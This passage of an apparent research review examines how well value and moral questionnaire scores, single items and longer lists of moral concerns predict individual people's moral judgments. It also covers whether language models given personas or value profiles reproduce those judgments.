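Say Maria gives a weight of 5 to the welfare of people close to her and 4 to following rules. She believes that the clerk's silence would help the friend (0.6) but break the hospital's rules (−0.5). Her judgment of keeping quiet is then 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, so she approves. If the friend were taking strong painkillers instead of expired medicine, she might consider the breach much more serious (−0.9). Her weights would be the same, but the total would be 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.9 = −0.6, and she would want the clerk to report it.

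Maria approves of keeping quiet only if

$$\frac{w_{\text{friends}}}{w_{\text{rules}}} > \frac{|b_{\text{rules}}|}{b_{\text{friends}}}$$

Her ranking guarantees only that the ratio on the left is greater than 1. The ratio on the right is about 0.8 for the expired medicine and 1.5 for the painkillers, so a researcher would also need to know how much more she cares about friends than about rules.

Questionnaire scores can't supply that ratio because the rating scale has no true zero. Raw scores of 5 and 4 have a ratio of 1.25, but if Maria's average over the whole questionnaire is 3, subtracting it to centre the scores gives 2 and 1, a ratio of 2. A researcher who used the centred scores as weights would predict that she approves of silence about the painkillers too. Neither ratio measures how serious a breach of the rules she would accept to help a friend. Researchers would have to ask her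 about actual trade-offs to learn that.

Several values that Maria considers less important than loyalty, such as the hospital's good order and fairness to other patients, could together outweigh it. But a weighted sum is the wrong model for her if she considers betraying a friend out of the question, because then no number of broken rules will change her mind.

Political opinions involve similar trade-offs between values. *Basic values, ideological self-placement, and voting* (2017) identifies the conflict between universalism and security as the critical one behind ideology. Two people with the same high scores on both values may disagree about immigration because one believes it is safe and the other believes it is dangerous.

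### How far shared beliefs keep the link stable

Value scores could still predict well if most people agree about which acts serve which values. The best evidence for such agreement is the second study in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. In it, 677 Brazilian and British students read short descriptions of acts and chose the value each one promoted most. For 86 of the 137 acts, students in both countries reliably chose the value the researchers had intended. For example, British students recognised saving water as a way to protect the environment, though they had rarely mentioned it.

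Ponizovskiy and colleagues' neutral vignettes also support this defence. Values predicted attitudes to the hiring, the ride and the course even when the text included nothing about those values. Many participants must therefore have interpreted the acts in the same way. Shared beliefs would also explain why some links, such as the link between tradition and religiosity, appear in many countries.

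But the students' task was fairly easy. They chose from six values, five of which the researchers had picked at random, and did not have to say how strongly the act served the value or whether it might harm another. Some answers still differed sharply. When asked about living your own life and not following the crowd, 83% of the British students chose freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline, two values from conflicting parts of Schwartz's circle.

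Agreement is also likely to be lowest on the questions that divide people most. In the opening chapter of *Values and Behavior*, Sagiv and Roccas note that people have appealed to equality both to defend and to oppose affirmative action, and that Australian politicians on opposite sides of the climate debate invoked the national interest. The defence therefore works best for acts such as littering, which most people judge alike, and worst for contested issues, where a developer who wants to serve people with differing values most needs to know what a particular user thinks.

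Beliefs may still be fairly uniform within a community. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people who value personal security will generally favour vaccination, but that among vaccine sceptics, those who value security most may be the most opposed. A researcher who knew which community someone belonged to could weight values differently for each community.

Asking about beliefs directly would be more precise, but no standard questionnaire exists. Ponizovskiy and colleagues warn that the definitions of basic values are often too general for such questions. People may agree that writing poetry is creative, but would probably be confused if a researcher asked whether it is a way to "form their views independently". Nineteen values and twenty cases also make 380 possible beliefs, so a developer would have to pick the few on which people are likely to differ. In the hospital clerk case, one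 question about whether expired medicine is dangerous would distinguish Maria from Tom.

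## What is lost when questionnaire answers are averaged into a few scores

Maria and Tom could get the same loyalty score from different answers. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5, Maria might give a 5 to the item about staying loyal to family members who have done something wrong, and a 1 to the item about being a team player. If Tom gives the same items a 1 and a 5, both of them average 3. The family item is much closer to the case of the hospital clerk, but a researcher who has only the averages can't tell which of them rated it higher.

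Items averaged into the same score often have little in common. Haidt's alpha of 0.70 for the six loyalty items implies that pairs of them correlate at only about 0.28 on average, and so share about 8% of their variance. Some of the remaining variance is noise, which averaging reduces, but some may be real differences between people. Personality psychologists have done the most to test whether those differences improve prediction.

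### Domains, facets and items

Personality psychologists usually describe people by the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each of these broad domains divides into narrower facets, and each facet score combines a few questionnaire items. Below the facets are nuances, narrow characteristics that a single item can capture and that averaging loses. Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, give the example of "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Is talkative", which both count towards sociability. A good listener might be sociable without being talkative. (Two items can also capture the same nuance, so a questionnaire has fewer nuances than items.)

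To find out what averaging costs, researchers predict the same outcome with three models, one using domain scores, one using facet scores and one using single items. The item model predicts person $i$'s outcome as

$$\hat{y}_i = b_0 + \sum_q b_q x_{iq}$$

where $x_{iq}$ is the person's answer to item $q$ and $b_q$ is the weight of that item. A model based on scores uses the same formula but gives every item in a scale the same weight. This works well if the items matter about equally, because there are fewer weights to estimate. If one item matters much more than the others, equal weights make the predictions worse.

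With dozens of overlapping items, ordinary regression would fit chance patterns. Researchers therefore use penalised regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_q |b_q| + \lambda_2 \sum_q b_q^2$$

The last two terms penalise large weights, so an item gets a large weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Researchers fit the models on two thirds or three quarters of the participants, measure accuracy on the rest, and usually repeat this with many random splits.

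Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, checked that their comparison does not favour models using individual questionnaire items merely because there are more items than broad trait scores. They simulated 9,000 people whose outcomes depended only on five broad traits. Models using the trait scores predicted better in 83% of cases, and the item models were about 96% as accurate. If item models clearly predict better with real data, the outcomes probably depend on something that the broad scores miss.

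### What the comparisons found

Seeboth and Mõttus used a British study of people born in the same week of 1958, and took most of their outcomes from a survey about five years after the personality questionnaire. Stewart and colleagues studied American adults, who reported outcomes ranging from forgiveness to criminal behaviour. Mõttus, Bates and colleagues, in *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality*, predicted Estonians' education, body mass index and eight habits, such as drinking and exercise. Nielsen and Kajonius (2024), in *Beyond the Big Five factors*, asked Swedish volunteers to rate six outcomes, including job satisfaction and empathy, with one question each.

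The table shows how much of the variation between people each kind of model explained in held-out data. The Estonian figures are medians and the others are averages.

| Study | People | Items | Outcomes | Domain model | Facet model | Item model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeboth and Mõttus | 8,719 | 50 | 40 | 4.2% | Not tested | 5.5% |
| Stewart and colleagues | 6,126 | 60 | 53 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
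| Mõttus and colleagues | 3,561 | 240 | 10 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Nielsen and Kajonius | 440 | 120 | 6 | 12% | 22.5% | 34% |

Item models predicted better than domain models for 37 of the 40 British outcomes, and better than both other models for 51 of the 53 American ones. *Measurement specificity with modern methods* (Speer, Christiansen and colleagues, 2022) also found that item models best predicted job performance ratings for 1,043 police officers. That result is useful because the outcome was not another self-report.

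The Swedish figures deserve the least weight, although they look the most impressive. Items explained 52% of the differences in satisfaction with social life, which people rated with a single question. According to Mõttus and colleagues, answers to single personality items correlate at about 0.65 when people repeat them after a week or two. If this question was about as reliable, the model explained four fifths of the stable variation after training on only about 295 people, which seems implausibly high. Nielsen and Kajonius call their sample "meager" and suggest that some outcomes were too similar to items in the questionnaire.

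The gain in the American study was modest. Explained variance rose from 16.6% to 20.9%, which raises the correlation between predictions and outcomes from about 0.41 to 0.46 and would put 65% of people on the predicted side of the median instead of 63%. The British gain would put about one more person in a hundred on the predicted side. Percentage improvements can make such gains look much larger. The British item model explained 484% more of the variance in exercise frequency than the domain model did, but the share explained rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

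A few of the British outcomes are attitudes or choices like those researchers try to predict from values. Using individual items as predictors raised the variance explained from 10.6% to 11.8% for racist attitudes, from 2.2% to 3.1% for voting Conservative rather than Labour, and from 2.5% to 3.1% for practising a religion. The largest gain was for education, from 13.6% to 21.2%.

Stewart and colleagues argue that even small gains are notable, because the developers of their questionnaire deliberately removed items that measured anything besides the Big Five and their facets. A questionnaire designed to cover nuances might therefore do better. This is plausible, but researchers have not yet agreed on a list of nuances or a standard questionnaire for measuring them.

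Item models were also more specific to the outcome they were built for, which matters when predicting judgments of particular cases. Stewart and colleagues tested how well a model built for one outcome predicted other outcomes, on a scale where 1 means it did as well as the models built for those outcomes. Domain models averaged 0.45 and item models 0.31 in one survey, and 0.34 and 0.24 in the other. Domain scores therefore tended to make similar predictions for different outcomes. Across moral cases, such a predictor would capture little beyond how harshly a person judges in general.

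### Removing the broad scores from the items

An item model might predict better than a score model just by using the broad traits more efficiently, without drawing any information from nuances. To test this, researchers regress each item on the domain or facet scores and keep only the residual, the part of the answer that those scores don't predict. They leave the item out of its own scale's score, since otherwise they would partly be predicting the item from itself. Then they repeat the comparison using only the residuals.

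In the two largest studies, residuals predicted almost as well as the original items and better than the domain scores. They explained 20.0% of the variance in the American study, compared with 20.9% for the original items, and 5.1% in the British study, compared with 5.5%. Stewart and colleagues conclude that nuances may provide all of the predictive power, including what psychologists usually attribute to domains and facets.

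The test cannot support such a strong conclusion, because the residuals together still contain the broad scores. Take a scale with two standardised items, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that correlate at $r$. The residuals are $x_1 - r x_2$ and $x_2 - r x_1$, and adding them gives

$$(x_1 - r x_2) + (x_2 - r x_1) = (1 - r)(x_1 + x_2)$$

This is the scale's total multiplied by a constant, so a model that has both residuals can rebuild the score that the researchers meant to remove. The same is almost always possible with more items. An ordinary regression would then make exactly the same predictions from the residuals as from the original answers, whether or not nuances mattered. Rebuilding the scores can require larger weights, so penalised regression makes it harder but doesn't prevent it.

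The Estonian results were more mixed. Using residuals reduced the items' predictive power by 10% for education, 22% for body mass index, 41% for smoking history and 62% for alcohol intake, though the residuals still predicted all four better than the facet scores did. The loss was about 70% or more for soft drinks and vegetables, and the residuals had no useful predictive power for walking and eating sweets. Broad traits may matter more for some of these outcomes than for others. The penalty may also have made it harder to rebuild the scores in this study, so the size of each drop is hard to interpret.

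Seeboth and Mõttus offer better evidence that nuances matter. For each outcome, they removed the five most predictive of the 50 items from the domain scores, and the scores then explained 19% less variance on average. Removing five random items reduced the explained variance by only about 1%. If only the broad traits were responsible, the choice of items should have mattered less. Pratiwi, Dusseldorp and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of psychological tests*, point out that shorter scales are less reliable, but removing random items shortens the scales too. The most predictive items might also be the best measures of the broad traits, which could explain part of the difference.

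### Items that resemble the outcome

Individual items can also predict an outcome better than averaged scores do because one of the items nearly duplicates the outcome. The American questionnaire includes "Has a forgiving nature", and forgiveness was among the outcomes that Stewart and colleagues predicted best. They also acknowledge that an item about being temperamental closely resembles a question about changing moods in one of their outcome measures.

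Overlap in content between items and outcomes does not explain all of the results. None of the British items mentioned voting, income, education or alcohol, yet items predicted all of these better than domain scores did. In Estonia, two items about overeating helped to predict body mass index. Removing them reduced the variance explained by the item model from 14.1% to 8.1%, which was still as much as the facet model explained with those items included.

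Overlap between a questionnaire item and the judgment it predicts matters more for some purposes than others. A psychologist learns little from finding that people who call themselves forgiving forgive others. But a developer who wants to predict one person's judgment benefits from an item that closely resembles the case being judged, and would lose information by averaging it with five others. A thirty-item questionnaire will rarely contain such an item, though.

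### How many people the models need

Pratiwi and colleagues found that individual items often predict worse than scale scores when there are few people to train on. They simulated questionnaires with 8 or 20 scales and training samples of 100, 300 or 500 people. When the outcome depended on the broad traits, item models never predicted best. Even when it depended directly on items, penalised regression on scale scores was most often the best method, and item models were best in only about a third of the conditions. Item models did best when only a quarter of the items in a relevant scale affected the outcome. When more than half did, averaging the items worked better.

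The simulation somewhat favoured averaging, because its scales were tidy and the items that mattered all had equal weights. In two small sets of real data, items predicted depression slightly better than scale scores did among 240 adults, while scale scores predicted job performance slightly better among 92 employees. For samples of a thousand or more, Pratiwi and colleagues recommend choosing between the two empirically.

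Models that use single items as predictors need large samples partly because single answers are noisy. When Mõttus and colleagues averaged people's own answers with those of a partner, relative or friend, the variance explained by items rose from 9.4% to 10.5% on average, while the variance explained by domains and facets hardly changed. Domain and facet scores were already averages of many answers, so they had less noise to remove.

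Since each case needs its own weights, a researcher would have to collect perhaps a thousand people's ratings of the clerk to learn which loyalty items matter in that case. Guessing the weights for a new case would also be harder with the Schwartz questionnaire's 57 items than with its 19 scores, unless a language model could read the raw answers and pick out the relevant ones.

### Value and moral items

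None of these questionnaires was designed to measure values or moral concerns, and all four studies in the table used the Big Five. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for Schwartz values or moral foundations, testing how well broad scores, narrower scores and single items each predict judgments in held-out data.

The closest studies do not compare single items with averaged scores. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) had 271 students complete several values questionnaires to see which model best predicted prosocial behaviour, mental health and pro-environmental behaviour. In *You Are Measuring Moral Foundations Wrong, and It Makes a Big Difference*, Wormley, Grimm and colleagues (2022) report that separating the effects of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's two item formats makes a big difference when predicting political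 attitudes. Plain averages may therefore be a poor way to score the questionnaire, but correcting them for format is not the same as using single items.

There is reason to expect items to help with moral judgments too. The loyalty items cover family and teams, and a case such as the clerk's may involve only one of these, which resembles the condition in which items did best in the simulation. But Seeboth and Mõttus asked 19 people to rate how broad or specific each British outcome was, and found that items had no greater advantage for specific outcomes than for broad ones. Items may therefore not help more with a narrow question, such as whether the clerk should report a friend, than with a broad one.

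Researchers may already have the data for a first test. They could check whether the individual questionnaire answers of the 416 Americans who rated the moral vignettes predict the ratings of each vignette better than their five averaged scores do. If the averages predicted better, however, the result would be hard to interpret, because there are so few people to train on.

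## Whether longer lists of moral concerns predict better

Models that use single items need many people to train on. Theorists have instead tried keeping the scores and adding more of them. This might help in cases like the hospital clerk's, where the medicine belongs to the hospital and goes to the friend's parent, because the five moral foundations include neither property nor family.

For prediction, a new dimension is worth adding only if it helps predict people's judgments in held-out data. Researchers often offer weaker evidence, such as showing that a longer list better fits the correlations among a questionnaire's own items. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) showed that existing models of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire fit poorly, and developed one that fit well. But answers can cluster neatly without revealing much about how people judge a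 specific case. Correlations with other questionnaires are also weak evidence when their questions are nearly the same.

### Splitting fairness in two

The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 items, six for each of six foundations. Atari and colleagues replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). One equality item is that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and one proportionality item is that people who work harder should end up with more money.

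Some people want both less inequality and bigger raises for hard workers. Across 19 countries, equality and proportionality scores had an average correlation of 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so the two concerns are not opposite ends of one scale.

Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality changes the expected political difference. Liberals scored higher on the original fairness scale, but some of its items, such as one about rich children inheriting money, are about equality. In the new data, holding the other foundations constant, each extra point of equality went with a position 0.57 points further left on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of proportionality with one 0.30 points further right. If two people have the same average across equality and proportionality, but one is a point higher on equality and a point lower on proportionality,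 the model would place that person 0.87 points further left. A single fairness score would not show this difference.

Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Being Equal*, similarly distinguished proportionality from equity. In a national American sample, they found that both were distinct from the original foundations and that equity consistently predicted political leaning. Proportionality divides people less sharply. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes it as a bridge between liberals and conservatives because both value it.

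How much a split improves prediction depends on the outcome. If two standardised scores correlate at $r_1$ and $r_2$ with an outcome and at $\rho$ with each other, using them separately instead of averaging them raises the variance explained by

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}$$

The gain is therefore large only when the two scores relate differently to the outcome. Atari and colleagues report correlations with two outcomes that illustrate this. The last two columns are calculated from those correlations and the 0.02 correlation between equality and proportionality in the same study.

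| Outcome | Correlation with equality | Correlation with proportionality | R² from their average | R² from both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for economic redistribution | 0.56 | −0.10 | 10.4% | 32.6% |
| Preference for rewarding merit | 0.42 | 0.50 | 41.5% | 41.8% |

The split triples the variance explained for redistribution and adds almost nothing for merit. Much of the gain for redistribution comes from overlap between the predictor and the outcome, because saying that everyone should earn the same is close to saying that the government should tax more to help the poor.

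Atari and colleagues also compared the whole revised questionnaire with the original, using 30 scores from other questionnaires on topics such as empathy, religiosity and authoritarianism. On average, the revised version explained 37% of the variance in these scores, and the original explained 30%. The revised version still did significantly better when they left proportionality out, so its advantage was not simply due to having more dimensions. More reliable scores may explain part of it. Alpha for care rose from 0.70 to 0.89, which could by itself increase the variance that care explains by about a quarter. None of the 30 outcomes was a judgment of a particular case. The researchers also calculated the percentages from the same data they used to fit the models.

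### Seven problems of cooperation

In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) derive their list from the theory of morality-as-cooperation. They argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they use game theory to distinguish these problems.

| Moral concern | Problem it helps to solve | Closest original foundation |
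|---|---|---|
| Family | Sharing resources with relatives | None |
| Group loyalty | Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty |
| Reciprocity | Exchanging favours without being exploited | None |
| Heroism | Settling conflicts through displays of strength or bravery | None |
| Deference | Settling conflicts by yielding | Authority |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness |
| Property | Respecting who already possesses something | None |

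The list omits care and sanctity because neither corresponds to a specific kind of cooperation. It covers the clerk's case better than the original foundations do because it includes both the friend's duty to a parent and the hospital's ownership of the medicine. A researcher would still need to know how Maria weighs one against the other.

In four studies, Curry and colleagues found support for their seven-part structure but not for the five-part structure of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* found a good fit only for the half of Curry's questionnaire that asks what is relevant to moral decisions. In *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues found that conservatism was consistently related to deference, one of the seven parts, much as it is to the authority foundation.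 They studied samples from the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands and an international online sample.

Researchers in Turkey compared the two approaches directly. They gave 1,099 people the revised foundations questionnaire, the relevance half of the cooperation questionnaire, and two economic games. In one game, people decided how much money to share with a passive partner. In the other, they decided how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. The revised foundations explained more of the variance in other psychological measures, but the cooperation scores better predicted generosity and cooperation in the games. The stakes were low because the researchers carried out the choices of only two participants, picked by lottery.

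In an earlier Turkish study, the cooperation questionnaire predicted political ideology and prosocial intentions better than the original foundations questionnaire did. The revised foundations questionnaire later did better than the cooperation questionnaire on similar, though not identical, outcomes. The revision rewrote every item but raised the number of scores only from five to six, so the reversal suggests that the quality of the items may matter as much as the number of concerns.

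### Fifteen dimensions chosen for their accuracy

Over and Greenberg, in *Research Report*, came closer to the required test by predicting judgments of individual cases. They started with 38 moral principles and 323 short scenarios. Two language models rated how strongly each scenario violated each principle, and a person settled any substantial disagreement. Then 359 Americans each rated how immoral about 130 of the scenarios were, from 0 to 5.

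For each participant, Over and Greenberg fitted a separate model of the form

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = a_i + \sum_k w_{ik}s_{jk}, \qquad w_{ik} \geq 0$$

where $s_{jk}$ is how strongly scenario $j$ involves principle $k$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that person $i$ appears to give that principle. They did not allow negative weights, on the ground that people may ignore a moral principle but hardly ever invert it. Whenever a weight came out negative or zero, they dropped the principle from that person's model and fitted it again.

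The researchers then cut the list from 38 principles to fifteen by removing vague ones, such as the golden rule, and those that barely improved accuracy or mattered to few people. The remaining fifteen include dishonesty, emotional pain, impurity, property rights and abuse of power. Keeping all 38 would have improved predictions only slightly, so this study gives little reason to use a list much longer than fifteen.

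On scenarios held back from fitting, the models had a median R² of 0.47 and a mean of 0.38. These figures refer to how one person's ratings vary from scenario to scenario, whereas the other, lower figures in this field refer to a different kind of variation. Much of the variation within one person's ratings reflects which acts nearly everyone considers worse. In the earlier invented example, differences between cases had a variance of 30, the person-by-case interaction 30 and instability 25. The average rating of each case would explain 30 of the 85 units of variance within one person's ratings, or 35%, without any information about that person. A comparison with a model that gave everybody the same fifteen weights would show how much the personal weights add.

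The weights seem to capture some real disagreement. In one scenario, a man's dog dies in a car accident and he cooks and eats it. The 45 people whose models had positive weights for both impurity and social taboos gave this an average rating of 4.2, while the 15 whose models had neither gave it 1.5. Part of the gap may be circular, because some people's ratings of this scenario may have helped set their weights.

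Over and Greenberg also fitted models based on seven moral foundations to the same ratings, but they used these models to study politics and did not compare their accuracy with that of the fifteen dimensions. Each person's weights come from dozens of their own moral judgments, whereas a questionnaire profile comes from general questions. The good predictions therefore support using the fifteen dimensions to describe cases, but do not show that fifteen questionnaire scores would predict equally well. The method would also miss Maria and Tom's disagreement about whether expired medicine is dangerous, because the scenario ratings are the same for everyone.

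### From ten Schwartz values to nineteen

The main evidence for Schwartz's nineteen values comes from how questionnaire items cluster. Without a test on held-out data of whether nineteen scores predict better than ten, his theory gives only a rough idea of how much the longer list could add. In the theory, values form a circle, and their correlations with an outcome should change gradually around it. Narrower values made by splitting one of the original ten should therefore relate to most outcomes in similar ways, so scoring them separately should usually add little.

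Suppose the correlations follow a smooth wave that peaks at 0.30, and the nineteen values are evenly spaced. The correlations of neighbouring values would differ by at most 0.10. If two neighbours correlate at 0.5 with each other, then by the formula above, separating them adds at most about one percentage point to the variance explained. Several splits together could add more, if the gain held up in new data.

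The gain could be larger when a case sets the two halves of a value against each other. Conformity divides into following rules and not upsetting other people. People who care about following rules might want the clerk to report the theft, while those who care about not upsetting others might want the clerk to keep quiet. If the two halves correlated with approval of reporting at 0.15 and −0.15, the old conformity score would explain none of the variance in approval, while the two new scores together would explain 9%. Opposite correlations like these would be an exception to the smooth wave, so researchers would have to look for them in judgments of actual cases.

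### Who counts morally

*Moral Expansiveness*, by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures who or what a person considers worthy of moral concern. A care score doesn't capture this, because it measures how much someone cares about suffering, and two people with the same score may disagree about whether a chicken or a convicted murderer deserves that care.

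Respondents place each of 30 entities, including relatives, outsiders, villains, animals, plants and parts of the environment, in one of four zones. The zones range from an inner circle of entities whose welfare they feel obliged to ensure (3 points) to outside the moral boundary (0 points). The total reflects both how many entities a person includes and how much concern they give each one.

Across six studies, the scale predicted several kinds of helping that require sacrifice, independently of established measures such as moral foundations, universalism values and empathy. People with higher scores volunteered more and were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns above their own and their country's interests, and to sacrifice their lives for others. Some of these outcomes are close to the scale's wording, since agreeing that one is personally responsible for an animal's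 welfare already implies some willingness to help it. Crimston and colleagues tested part of this objection and found that the scale measured more than a general sense of responsibility.

The total loses some useful information about which entities a person cares about. Someone who gives fifteen entities the highest concern and the rest none would score 45, and so would someone who gives half the list moderate concern and the other half minimal concern. Jaeger and Wilks found that differences in which targets people favour matter as much as their overall generosity. A model of judgments about animals or rivers should therefore probably use the individual placements.

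### Sixty values in people's explanations

People mention far more considerations than any of these questionnaires measure. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The dataset includes 51,776 verdicts, each with an explanation. A language model extracted 3,783 distinct value expressions from explanations written by people and by other language models. Clustering software and five human reviewers reduced these to 60 values.

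In the human explanations, the ten most common values made up only 35% of all mentions. Autonomy was the most common, at 5.5%, followed by compassion and respect. The exact number 60 means little because the clusters were poorly separated (0.09 on a measure where 1 means fully distinct and scores near 0 mean overlapping) and the final list counts care, compassion and well-being separately.

People also gave their explanations along with their verdicts. Someone who decided that the clerk should keep quiet may cite compassion, while someone who decided that the clerk should speak up may cite honesty. Knowing the reason would make the verdict easy to guess, but a researcher trying to predict Maria's verdict does not yet have her explanation. If Haidt and his colleagues are right that people reason mostly to justify their intuitions, the values people cite may not be what led them to their verdicts.

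Russo and colleagues found that the longer list helped language models reproduce the share of people who judged an act acceptable. They gave the models randomly drawn sets of values, in which the values people cited more often on the dilemma's topic were more likely to appear. With these sets, the average gap between the models' share of "acceptable" answers and people's share fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. Sets based on six moral foundations brought no improvement. The citation frequencies came from the whole dataset, including comments on the dilemmas used in the test. Because none of the sets described an actual person, the result doesn't show whether the longer list helps predict an individual's judgment.

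### Reasons to keep the list short

Each added scale makes it harder to compare people across cultures, because every scale has to work the same way everywhere. Atari and colleagues tested this in 19 countries, accepting a scale if no more than 25% of its statistical parameters differed between countries. Five of the six foundations passed, though loyalty barely did, at 24.6% for one type of parameter. Sanctity failed at 39.5%, so people with the same underlying concern may give different answers depending on where they live. Over and Greenberg's list is even more tied to a particular culture, since one of its fifteen dimensions is agreement with Christian teaching, which they would replace or supplement in other cultures.

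Measuring more concerns also either lengthens the questionnaire or makes the scores less reliable. If a six-item score has a reliability of 0.80, splitting it into two three-item scores lowers the reliability of each to about 0.67.

A short list is easier for users to read and correct, and it may still describe broad differences well. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements by priority. The statements covered all nineteen Schwartz values, but they found only three shared viewpoints. Of the 35 people, 22 mainly matched one viewpoint, which emphasised empathy and protection. The method extracts a few common patterns from a small sample, so it cannot show that three viewpoints are enough to predict individual judgments.

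Developers could also keep a long list in the background and show each user only the relevant part. More than half of Over and Greenberg's participants needed eight or fewer of the fifteen dimensions, and different people needed different ones. These shorter profiles would need careful labels, because a weight of zero on a dimension does not always mean that the user doesn't care about it. A user who cares about unfairness might find it missing from the profile because the weight on inequality already accounts for the same judgments.

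## What happens when language models are given personas or value scores

To give a language model a person's value scores, researchers must first turn them into text. They put this text in a prompt, have the model answer as that person would, and compare its answers with human ones. For example, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, began each prompt with details about a real person, such as race, gender and age, followed by a post that the person had rated, the question and the answer options. They treated the model's choice as a prediction of that person's rating. A description of someone's values can be as short as one or two sentences. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told models to imagine being "a person who greatly values power" and added Schwartz's definition of power.

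Researchers use such prompts to test both steering and matching, which are easy to confuse. Steering is whether the text shifts the model's answers in the intended direction, and matching is whether those answers agree with the answers of the person described. If a model given Maria's profile emphasizes friendship more than it otherwise would, the steering has worked. But Tom has the same scores as Maria and wants the clerk to report the theft. The model would give the same advice for both of them, so it can't match them both.

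### How much personas explain about people

Hu and Collier first measured how much the persona details explained about the human ratings, without using a language model. They took ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and fitted a regression of the form

$$y_{ij} = \mu + c_j + \sum_k b_k x_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of text $j$, $c_j$ is the effect of the text, $x_{ik}$ are the persona variables and $b_k$ are their weights.

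The persona variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variation in ratings. (Hu and Collier give the lower end as 1.4%, but their results include one dataset at 0.5%.) Differences between texts explained 20% to 73%. Among people rating the same text, the persona variables explained roughly 1% to 15% of the variation.

These low figures don't rule out better results with value scores, because seven of the ten datasets recorded only basic demographics. The regression also gave each persona variable the same weight for every text, so it could capture a group's general harshness but not the person-by-case interaction, such as one group objecting more to insults and another to swearing.

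For comparison, Hu and Collier predicted how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, and persona variables explained 72% of the variation. They suggest that political polarisation has made votes more predictable. But the personas for this survey also included people's attitudes and behaviour, and some political attitudes, such as strong loyalty to a party, are nearly the same thing as a vote.

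Results for other questions in the survey fit this explanation. Persona variables explained 66% of the variation in approval of the president's handling of the economy, but 24% of the variation in opinions on adoption by gay couples and 22% in opinions on immigration checks. These figures are probably too high, because Hu and Collier measured them on the same 600 people they used to fit the regression. In one toxicity dataset, persona variables explained 10.6% of the variation in the full data but 20% in a sample of 600 ratings.

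### What models did with the personas

Personas did little to help models predict individual ratings. Hu and Collier tested six large models, including GPT-4, on samples from four of the datasets. In three, adding personas changed the average R² by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the fourth, most of the gain came from one model, whose R² rose from 17% to 40%. Persona variables explained only 3% of the variation in that sample, so most of that model's improvement must have had another cause. Perhaps the extra text made the task clearer.

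In one dataset, personas reduced the models' average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but did not improve R². R² in this analysis does not measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so the personas seem to have corrected how harshly the models judged overall without helping them tell people apart.

Personas helped most with texts that many people rated slightly differently, for example 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They helped less when the ratings were far apart.

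On 21 questions from the election survey, one of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that a regression could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the model's predictions often explained almost nothing. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of the details in a persona, but no model can recover information about a person that the persona doesn't contain.

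In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested five open models on 15 demographic groups and found that the way a persona is written can also significantly affect the results. They also found that models struggle to simulate marginalised groups. Hu and Collier consider the effect of wording minimal, but one model's R² for the presidential vote ranged from 28% to 39% when they changed only the order of the details in the persona.

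### Which chatbot replies people agree with

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide the best data on whether value scores predict which chatbot replies a user likes. For *Value Portrait*, they collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, a Reddit forum or an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. They then recruited 681 people to rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and to fill in the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. Each reply received about 46 ratings.

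Han and colleagues tagged a reply with a value if people's ratings of the reply had a statistically significant correlation, stronger than 0.30 in either direction, with their scores on that value. Of the 5,200 possible tags (520 replies times ten values), 549, or 10.6%, met this standard. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, counted only positive correlations and found 286 tags on 221 replies. So for 42% of the replies, people who scored higher on at least one value were noticeably more likely to agree with the reply.

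Many of these tags are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, about 4% of correlations would pass the test even if values were unrelated to the ratings. That would produce over 200 of the 549 tags.

The pass rate also gives a rough idea of how strong the typical relationship is. If the observed correlations are normally distributed around zero and 10.6% of them are beyond 0.30, their variance must be about 0.034. Sampling error with $n = 46$ raters accounts for much of this:

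$$\sigma^2_{\text{true}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{observed}} - \frac{1}{n-1} \approx 0.034 - 0.022 = 0.012$$

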